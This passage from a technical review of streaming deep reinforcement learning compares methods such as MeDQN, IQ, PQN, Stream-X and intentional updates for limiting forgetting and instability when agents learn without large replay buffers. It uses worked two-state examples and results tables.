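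In five full Atari games, MeDQN(R) with a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions beat DQN with a buffer of one million in three games and matched it in the other two. The smaller buffer cut total memory use from 8.9 to 3.1 gigabytes. Training was also faster in all five games, because MeDQN(R) updated its network less often.

A generative model could provide more realistic states without storing them. The review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several agents that rehearse on generated experience, mostly to remember separate tasks learned in sequence. Nolle and colleagues caution that generative models seem to work only for small numbers of tasks, because the models have limited capacity.

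### How errors pass into the copy

The refresh interval matters even more when the agent also uses the target network to preserve old outputs. Suppose that in the two-state example the agent trains on B and gives equal weight to keeping v(A) close to the target network's value for A. At first this has the same effect as replaying A, because the target network gives the correct value of 10. But when the agent refreshes the target network from its current network, it copies any error that training on B has introduced into v(A), and then tries to preserve the wrong value.

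If the agent refreshes the copy every five updates, v(A) settles at about 5.1, not much better than the 3.6 it reached with no protection. If it refreshes every 50 updates, v(A) settles at about 9.7. Replaying A's stored reward of 10 would avoid this problem, because it would correct the estimate however far it had drifted.

Longer intervals between target-network updates are not always better, because they leave the bootstrapped targets out of date and preserve early mistakes. Lan and colleagues found that MeDQN(U) did better in MinAtar with a shorter interval, and chose 300 steps, compared with 1,000 for DQN.

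### Dividing the states into groups

Zhang and colleagues' method, IQ, sorts states into a few clusters as they arrive and gives each cluster its own output layer, or head. All heads share the earlier layers of the network. When the agent trains one head, a distillation penalty keeps the outputs of the others close to those of an earlier copy of the network. The penalty's weight rises as the agent explores less.

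The penalty is less direct than MeDQN's because it compares the other heads' outputs at states in the current batch, rather than at the old states where the agent uses those heads. It therefore protects old estimates only to the extent that keeping outputs steady at current states also preserves the shared features at old ones.

The table gives each agent's highest average return during training, over five runs. The maximum return in this version of Cartpole is 500, and in Acrobot, returns closer to zero are better.

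| Buffer size | Cartpole, DQN | Cartpole, IQ | Acrobot, DQN | Acrobot, IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 489 | −222 | −92 |
| 100 | 422 | 499 | −89 | −86 |
| 50,000 | 498 | 500 | −85 | −83 |

With a buffer of one transition, IQ came close to the best scores in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested three of the methods that make updates more local: sparse features, gated units and binned inputs. With the same buffer, these reached only 137 to 296 in Cartpole. But peak scores don't show later collapses, which matter most for judging forgetting. IQ also still needed a larger buffer in Pendulum, a swing-up task like Baddeley's, where it scored −1,018 with one stored transition and −140 with 50,000.

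Removing the clusters or the penalty made IQ perform worse in most tasks. In Pendulum with a buffer of 100, however, a single head with the penalty outperformed the full method, so dividing the states does not always help.

The researchers measured interference by how much each update raised the average squared TD error on the 10,000 most recent transitions. IQ had less interference than the other methods in almost all settings of the classic control tasks. This supports their explanation, but recent transitions may not include the states the agent has gone longest without visiting.

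The Atari experiments compared only scores. With a replay buffer of 10,000, IQ raised DQN's peak score in *Breakout* from 71.6 to 90.5. It made almost no difference in *Pong* (16.2 and 16.7), and neither agent learned much in *Freeway*.

### Deep Q-learning without either aid

Gallici and colleagues removed the large replay buffer and the target network from deep Q-learning. Their algorithm, PQN, runs many copies of the environment at once and trains on the combined data as they arrive. It also uses layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard average and spread. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds on PQN with a different network design, notes that PQN also replaces one-step targets with the multi-step targets of TD(λ), so it relies less on bootstrapping.

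Like replay, the parallel copies make the data in each update more varied. But all the copies follow the current policy, so if that policy stops visiting a region, the region disappears from the data at once. A replay buffer would keep data from that region for a while.

Normalization can partly replace a target network. In Sutton and Barto's example of divergence, an update moves the next state's value further than the current state's. An update to the output weights cannot do this if all feature vectors have the same length. Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalization, together with a penalty on large weights, can make TD learning converge even with off-policy data. Their proof assumes shrinking step sizes and data from a stable distribution.

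That protects against divergence but not against forgetting, because equal lengths do not make the features of different states less similar. In the two-state example, the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) already have the same length, and a long stay at B still ruined the estimate for A.

PQN's scores in Atari were competitive with Rainbow's, and it trained up to 50 times faster than DQN. Q-learning can therefore work well without a large replay buffer or a target network when many environments run in parallel, but these results do not measure how much PQN forgets.

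### What the protection costs

| Method | What the agent keeps | Computation | Main delay | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Up to a million transitions | One batch per update | New data wait in the buffer | Parking success |
| Target network | A copy of the network | Little extra | Targets wait for a refresh | Interference and return |
| Online-aware training | 10,000 transitions | 5 to 20 small steps per update | Each update moves only part of the way | Interference and return |
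| MeDQN | 32 to 100,000 transitions and a copy | A second batch, but fewer updates | The penalty resists corrections | Return, and the preferred action in one state |
| IQ | 1 to a million transitions and a copy | 24 to 33 percent more than DQN | Early clusters are inaccurate | Interference in control tasks, return in Atari |
| PQN | No large buffer or copy | Many environments at once | No wait for a refresh | Return and speed |

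Choosing more carefully what to keep in a buffer also takes computation. *Adaptive Memory Crystallization for Autonomous AI Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a method that reassesses all 100,000 stored experiences about every 200 steps, which adds about 15 percent to training time.

All of these agents learn while they act, so they are online in the broad sense. However, PQN needs many copies of its environment, which a single robot does not have. The others can learn from a single stream, but in these experiments they all stored transitions, and all except IQ with its smallest buffer reused them later. Even that version of IQ kept an earlier copy of its network.

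## Does limiting the size of each update make learning without replay stable?

Until recently, streaming agents that used deep networks usually failed on hard tasks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) calls this failure the "stream barrier".

### The stream barrier

To demonstrate the barrier, they modified DQN, SAC and PPO to use only a single transition for each update, and called the resulting agents DQN1, SAC1 and PPO1. DQN1 soon failed in every Atari game they tested. A classic actor–critic method, which trains one network for the policy (the actor) and another for the values (the critic), diverged on simulated robots even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹. But DQN1 and classic Q-learning with eligibility traces both learned in the simpler MinAtar games, so the barrier depends on the task.

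Poorly chosen settings could have caused these failures, so for a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers tried 30 settings of each baseline on every task and used the best one. Their own streaming agents used a single setting for all the tasks in each group. In this table, 0 means no better than random play and 1 means the best result any of the compared agents achieved on that task.

| Tasks | Agent | Median score |
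|---|---|---|
| 58 Atari games | DQN1 | Below 0.001 |
| 58 Atari games | One-step Q-learning, no replay | 0.148 |
| 58 Atari games | Stream SARSA (new) | 0.975 |
| 58 Atari games | DQN with a million stored transitions | 0.662 |
| 50 simulated control tasks | SAC1 | 0.044 |
| 50 simulated control tasks | PPO1 | 0.072 |
| 50 simulated control tasks | Stream RAC (new) | 0.519 |
| 50 simulated control tasks | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1.0 |

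The new agents overcome the barrier. On Atari, Stream SARSA beats DQN with replay, though later agents with replay, such as Rainbow, score well above DQN. On the control tasks, ordinary SAC and PPO still do better, although the comparison favors them by taking the better of the two on each task.

DQN1 kept its target network, so a target network alone does not make streaming work. The low scores don't show that the baselines forgot, because an agent can also fail if its estimates diverge or it never learned much. Elsayed and colleagues blame the failures mainly on occasional large updates, unstable activations inside the network and badly scaled data.

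### Overshooting

An update overshoots when it moves an estimate past its target. Suppose a state has one feature with a value of 10, its estimate is 0 and its target is 10. With a step size of α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10, so the estimate jumps to 100. The error is now −90, and the next update takes the estimate to −800. If the feature had a value of 1, the same step size would remove only a tenth of the error.

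In general, each update at a state s multiplies the error there by 1 − αk(s, s) if the target stays fixed. The update overshoots when αk(s, s) is greater than 1, and the error grows when it is greater than 2. In a neural network, the length of the gradient varies between states and changes during training, so a step size that suits one state can be far too large for another. Averaging over a batch reduces the effect of an unusually long gradient, but a streaming agent applies that gradient in full.

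Overshooting also makes interference worse, because an update that moves v(B) ten times too far also moves v(A) ten times too far.

### How Stream-X limits each step

Elsayed and colleagues named their family of algorithms Stream-X. To detect overshooting, they use the effective step size, which is the fraction of the TD error that an update removes:

ξ = (δ − δ₊)/δ

Here δ₊ is the TD error for the same transition after the update. A value above 1 means that the TD error has changed sign. The agent could try an update, compute ξ and reduce the step size until ξ was small enough, but each attempt would require another pass through the network. The researchers therefore derived a limit that the agent can compute in advance. With an eligibility trace z, the update adds αδz to the weights. To first order,

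ξ ≈ αz·(∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′))

(Their printed version has the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the next step.) If no entry of the difference in parentheses is larger than 1 in absolute value, ξ cannot exceed α‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the trace's entries. They argue that this condition is reasonable because successive states are usually close together and have similar gradients. They then add a safety factor κ, set to 2 for values and 3 for policies, and reduce the step further when the TD error is large:

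α ≤ 1/(κ max(|δ|, 1)‖z‖₁)

The agent uses this limit or its ordinary step size, whichever is smaller.

The limit also restricts how much an update can change the value estimates of other states. The absolute weight changes add up to at most 1/κ, or 0.5 for the value network, however large the TD error is. To first order, then, no state's estimate can change by more than half the largest absolute entry in its own gradient.

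In the two-state example, with κ = 2 and no traces, the first update at B lowers v(A) from 10 to 9.7 instead of 6.8. But v(B) also falls more slowly, from 8 to only 7.6. After 20 updates at B, v(B) is 0.9 and v(A) is 4.3. If the agent stays at B longer, v(A) still falls to 3.6, as it would with any smaller step size, so the slower pace helps only if the agent returns to A before then. Elsayed and colleagues similarly claim only that the limit may reduce forgetting "to some extent".

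### The other parts of Stream-X

Stream-X uses eligibility traces to learn more from each transition, since the agent cannot use it again. Traces also make overshooting more likely. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, a run of identical gradients produces a trace almost five times as large as a single gradient.

Layer normalization keeps the scale of the activations steady as the weights change. The agent also standardizes its observations and scales its rewards, using running averages that require no stored data. In Mountain Car, standardizing the observations would put velocity on a similar scale to position, so the network could more easily distinguish cars moving in opposite directions.

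Sparse initialization starts training with 90 percent of each unit's incoming weights set to zero. Elsayed and colleagues include it to reduce interference, but they did not measure interference, and training can still change the zero weights, so the benefit could have another cause. At a sparsity of 95 percent, rounding removes every connection from a unit with ten inputs, so the output of a first layer made of such units does not initially depend on the observation. The revised version distributes the connections across layers to make this less likely.

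The researchers then removed one part at a time from Stream AC, their actor–critic agent, on simulated robots. When they replaced the step-size limit with a well-tuned Adam optimizer, or left the observations and rewards unscaled, the agent no longer improved. Removing layer normalization hurt performance badly in every task. Without sparse initialization, which they had included to reduce interference, the agent still learned, but more slowly. These results suggest that much of the stream barrier came from unstable updates rather than from forgetting.

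The step-size limit has a drawback in large networks. Adding weights tends to increase ‖z‖₁, which makes the step smaller for every weight. The 2026 revision therefore replaces the limit with a separate rule for each weight i. If the proposed change is uᵢ = δzᵢ, the agent keeps a slowly decaying maximum mᵢ of its absolute value and updates the weight as follows:

mᵢ ← max(βmᵢ, |uᵢ|)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αuᵢ/mᵢ

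No weight can move by more than α, even when a large change follows a long run of small ones. With RMSProp, a sudden large gradient can move a weight by almost 32α at a typical decay rate of 0.999, because the running average adjusts slowly. But the new rule no longer limits the total change across all the weights, so thousands of small changes can still combine to move an estimate a long way.

### Choosing the change before the step size

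Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, decide how far an estimate should move and then calculate the step size that will move it that far. They want each update to remove a fixed fraction η of the TD error, so v(s) should move by ηδ. To first order, an ordinary update moves it by αδ‖∇v(s)‖², where ‖∇v(s)‖ is the length of the gradient. Setting the two equal gives

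α = η/‖∇v(s)‖²

For the state whose feature was 10, η = 0.5 gives a step size of 0.005, and the estimate moves from 0 to 5. If the feature were 1, the step size would be 0.5 and the estimate would also move to 5. Signal-processing engineers have used the same idea since the 1960s under the name normalized least mean squares.

This rule treats the target as fixed, whereas the effective step size ξ includes the target's movement. The difference matters when successive states have similar gradients. Suppose an update moves v(s) by five times the TD error δ, and the target moves 0.9 times as far. The estimate is now 4δ past its original target, but the new TD error is 5δ × 0.9 + δ − 5δ = 0.5δ. Because the TD error has halved without changing sign, ξ does not reveal the overshoot. Stream-X relies on its extra assumption about gradients to prevent such steps, while an intentional update directly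 controls how far v(s) moves.

With eligibility traces, one update changes the estimates for many recent states, so Sharifnassab and colleagues control the combined change:

√(Σ (γλ)ʲ × (change in the estimate for the state j steps ago)²) ≈ η|δ|

Calculating this exactly would require the gradients at all the recent states. The researchers avoid storing them by using the fact that the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. This gives a more cautious step size,

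α = η/(√σ̄ ‖z‖)

where σ̄ is the sum of the squared lengths of past gradients, with older ones counting less. (Their algorithm actually keeps a weighted average instead of this sum. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, this makes the steps about 2.2 times as large as the derivation allows.) The full method also scales each weight's step in the manner of RMSProp and clips extreme TD errors.

The simpler formula η/‖z‖² would not work as well. When recent gradients all point in the same direction, the trace is nearly five times as long as one gradient, so the simpler formula would move each estimate only about a fifth as far as it would when past gradients are negligible.

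### Results and ablations

The researchers tested an actor–critic version, Intentional AC, on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They used η = 0.5 for values and 0.05 for the policy in every task. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The table also shows ablations, each with one stabilizing part removed. Ant is a four-legged robot, and Humanoid is a two-legged one.

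| Version | Ant, Intentional AC | Ant, Stream AC | Humanoid, Intentional AC | Humanoid, Stream AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 5,513 | 4,898 | 6,227 | 4,920 |
| No sparse initialization | 3,818 | 2,039 | 2,503 | 610 |
| No reward scaling | 5,423 | 558 | 5,534 | 1,011 |
| No observation scaling | 4,509 | 3,604 | 718 | 382 |
| No layer normalization | 2,323 | 2,541 | 2,776 | 651 |

Stream AC and intentional updates differ most clearly without reward scaling. Stream AC's limit treats every TD error above 1 as if it were about 1, so it probably learned too slowly when unscaled rewards made most errors large. Intentional updates grow in proportion to the TD error, up to a clipping threshold that adapts to the error's usual size. Even with better step sizes, Humanoid still needed scaled observations, and both robots did much worse without layer normalization.

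In a separate ablation of the update, clipping TD errors made almost no difference. RMSProp-style scaling and the σ̄ term improved the results, but performance remained competitive without either. However, normalizing the size of the weight change was not enough alone, since an RMSProp agent with that kind of normalization learned nothing useful in three MuJoCo tasks.

On Atari and MinAtar, an intentional version of Q-learning was competitive with batch methods. The researchers estimate that SAC uses about 140 times as many arithmetic operations per update as Intentional AC.

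Sharifnassab and colleagues also tested value learning on its own. They froze a trained policy, trained a new value network on the resulting stream, and compared its estimates with actual returns. Intentional TD had lower errors than Stream TD throughout training. These errors are better evidence about values than an agent's score, but they are averaged over all the states the policy visits, so they don't separate recently visited states from those not visited for a long time.

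Another check, run without traces, compared the actual change in v(s) with the intended change. In each of the three tasks, the ratio of actual to intended change was between 0.87 and 1.08 for at least 98 percent of updates. The first-order formula is therefore accurate at the state the agent has just visited, but the check did not cover other states.

### Side effects at other states

In the two-state example, the gradients at A and B both have length 1, so with η = 0.5 the intentional step size is 0.5. This is the same step size as in the original example and it does the same damage to v(A), so well-sized steps do not prevent interference.

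They can also increase it when the visited state has an unusually short gradient. The agent then needs a large weight change to move the estimate by the intended amount, and that change shifts the estimates for states with longer gradients even more. Sharifnassab and colleagues identify this problem themselves.

Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 at B and 1 at A, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, the TD error at B is 1, and η = 0.5. Then k(B, B) = 0.01 and k(A, B) = 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The step size is 0.5/0.01 = 50. The update moves v(B) by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, as intended, but it moves v(A) by 50 × 0.08 = 4. If v(A) was correct, its squared error rises from 0 to 16, while the squared error at B falls only from 1 to 0.25.

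The opposite happens when B has a long gradient. If its length were 10, the intentional update would move v(B) by 0.5 and v(A) by only 0.04. An ordinary update with α = 0.5 would move them by 50 and 4. Intentional updates therefore change the values of other states less than fixed-step-size updates do when the visited state has a long gradient, and more when it has a short one.

As a safeguard, the researchers propose limiting the step when the gradient is much shorter than usual. If u is its squared length and ū is a running average of u, the step size becomes

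α = η/max(u, √(uū))

In the example, u is 0.01. If ū is 1, the step size falls from 50 to 5, so v(B) moves by 0.05 and v(A) by 0.4. This makes the damage at A much smaller, but v(A) still moves eight times as far as v(B), and the agent learns a tenth as much about B.

The safeguard did not improve results in MuJoCo, possibly because such extreme updates were rare there. The researchers measured the size of each weight change relative to its TD error in three tasks. For the value network, the 99th percentile was only 1.84 times the average, whereas the update in the example would be ten times as large as one at a state with a typical gradient. Layer normalization may also have kept gradient lengths fairly even. But the researchers judged the safeguard by its effect on performance, so it could have reduced damage to some value estimates without changing the score.

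Varying the step size from state to state also gives states with short gradients more influence on the weights, because they get larger steps. If a linear function cannot fit every state, this changes which errors remain. Sharifnassab and colleagues consider this acceptable because an agent in a changing stream never settles on a final solution.

### Adam and the choice of loss

Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies Adam as a major source of instability, and their own agents failed when trained with it. Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*. They report that the updates used by DQN work well in a streaming setting, as do those used by C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns instead of a single average. They also found C51 competitive with Stream Q,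 the Q-learning version of Stream-X, on 55 Atari games.

They attribute robust performance to a loss with a bounded derivative, which prevents one very bad prediction from causing an enormous update, and to an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step to the variability of its gradients, as Adam does. C51 has both properties. Squared error lacks the first because its derivative grows with the TD error. Adaptive Q(λ), which combines these ideas with eligibility traces, scored nearly twice the human baseline on the same games and outperformed existing methods on every measure.

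These results conflict with DQN1's near-zero score in the revised Stream-X experiments, where the researchers also tuned Adam's settings for each game. Details of the network or the loss may explain the difference. For example, that version of DQN1 did not use layer normalization. The 2026 methods, the revised Stream-X and Intentional AC, both scale the step separately for each weight.

Adam's success at Atari does not show whether it causes more forgetting than other optimizers. When Ashley and colleagues compared optimizers on value prediction, the answer depended on how they measured forgetting.

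### Changing the objective or adding a prediction task

QRC(λ), which Elelimy and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the agent's objective to one based on the projected Bellman error. Unlike the semi-gradient update of TD(0), this objective accounts for the target's dependence on the weights. This addresses divergence more directly than limiting step sizes does, but different states still share weights.

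Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, tried to extract more information from each transition by training the agent's network both to estimate values and to predict its own internal representations of the next five states. Their agents stored a few recent states and could use a target network, so they were not purely streaming.

Successive observations are similar, so the prediction task's gradients tend to push the weights in the same direction repeatedly. The researchers therefore subtract the part of each new gradient that points along a running average of earlier ones. For example, if the average points along (1, 0) and the new gradient is (0.8, 0.6), only (0, 0.6) remains.

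In the two-state example, B's gradient is (0.8, 0.6) and A's is (1, 0), so the same operation would leave an update along (0, 0.6), which changes v(B) without changing v(A). But Nilaksh and colleagues apply this projection only to the prediction task, not to the value updates. The running average mostly reflects recent gradients, so projecting against it would do little to protect a state the agent left long ago.

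Stream Q also required removing the part of the prediction update that pointed along the value update, because the two often conflicted. The table shows scores on 26 Atari games after 40 million frames. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Agent | Values only | With prediction task | With the first projection | With both projections |
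|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRC(λ) | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 | Not tested |
| Stream Q | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Streaming DQN | 0.12 | 0.22 | Not tested | Not tested |

The prediction task helped QRC(λ) greatly, though results varied widely and each agent had only five runs per game. The small store of states does not explain the gains, because giving streaming DQN a replay buffer of five transitions raised its score only from 0.12 to 0.13.

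The researchers attribute the improvement to richer representations. As evidence, they report that effective rank, which measures how many independent features the network's representations contain, rose from 43 to 1,257 for QRC(λ) and from 466 to 913 for Stream Q. For streaming DQN, however, it hardly changed (519 and 527) even though the score nearly doubled, so effective rank cannot fully explain the improvement. Richer features could reduce interference by making different states easier to separate, but the experiments did not test this.

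### Does a high return show that old values survive?

An agent can earn a high return even when its value estimates are badly damaged. An actor–critic agent trains its policy on TD errors, which may be small even when the values are very inaccurate.

Many of the standard tasks also give agents little opportunity to forget. A walking robot passes through similar states with every stride, so it can correct its estimates before large errors build up. A long game in which the agent rarely returns to an early area would be a harder test. Even there, an agent could repeatedly forget and relearn but still finish with a good score.

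The Stream-X revision includes an experiment with longer absences, in which agents trained on Ant for 20 million steps while the floor switched between high and low friction every 2 million. Stream AC recovered after the changes and continued to improve over repeated visits. SAC did not match this with any buffer size from one transition to a million. But recovery can come from retained knowledge or fast relearning, and the experiment does not separate them. Freezing the agent just before each switch and testing it on the other floor could do so. The two floors are also more like separate tasks than regions of one task.

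Stream TD's electricity experiment could provide a simpler test. The agent predicted future temperatures in a power transformer from two years of readings, taken every 15 minutes. Its predictions became accurate, but the researchers scored only the predictions it made while learning. Running the final network on the earliest readings would show whether it could still predict the temperatures that followed.

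In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then switched to streaming updates. They changed nothing else for the first 500,000 steps after the switch, then disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals.

The robots could maintain their performance after the switch to streaming, and adaptation sometimes raised the success rate by as much as 90 percent over the original policy. The choice of optimizer strongly affected stability, and layer normalization could help the robots adapt. In object-manipulation tasks, however, performance declined over time and recovery was limited in the more complex settings.

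The period before the change shows that streaming updates need not destroy a trained policy. But the robot was still practicing the same task, so it could correct errors as they arose. After the conditions changed, the researchers tested it only under the new conditions, and they explicitly left forgetting out of the study. The decline in manipulation could reflect forgetting, loss of plasticity or unstable updates.

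Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Sharifnassab and colleagues report a direct test of whether old values survive. The fixed-policy experiment with Intentional TD would need only a small change to test this. The researchers already have accurate returns to compare with the network's estimates, so they could group the test states by how long ago the agent last visited a similar state and report the error for each group.
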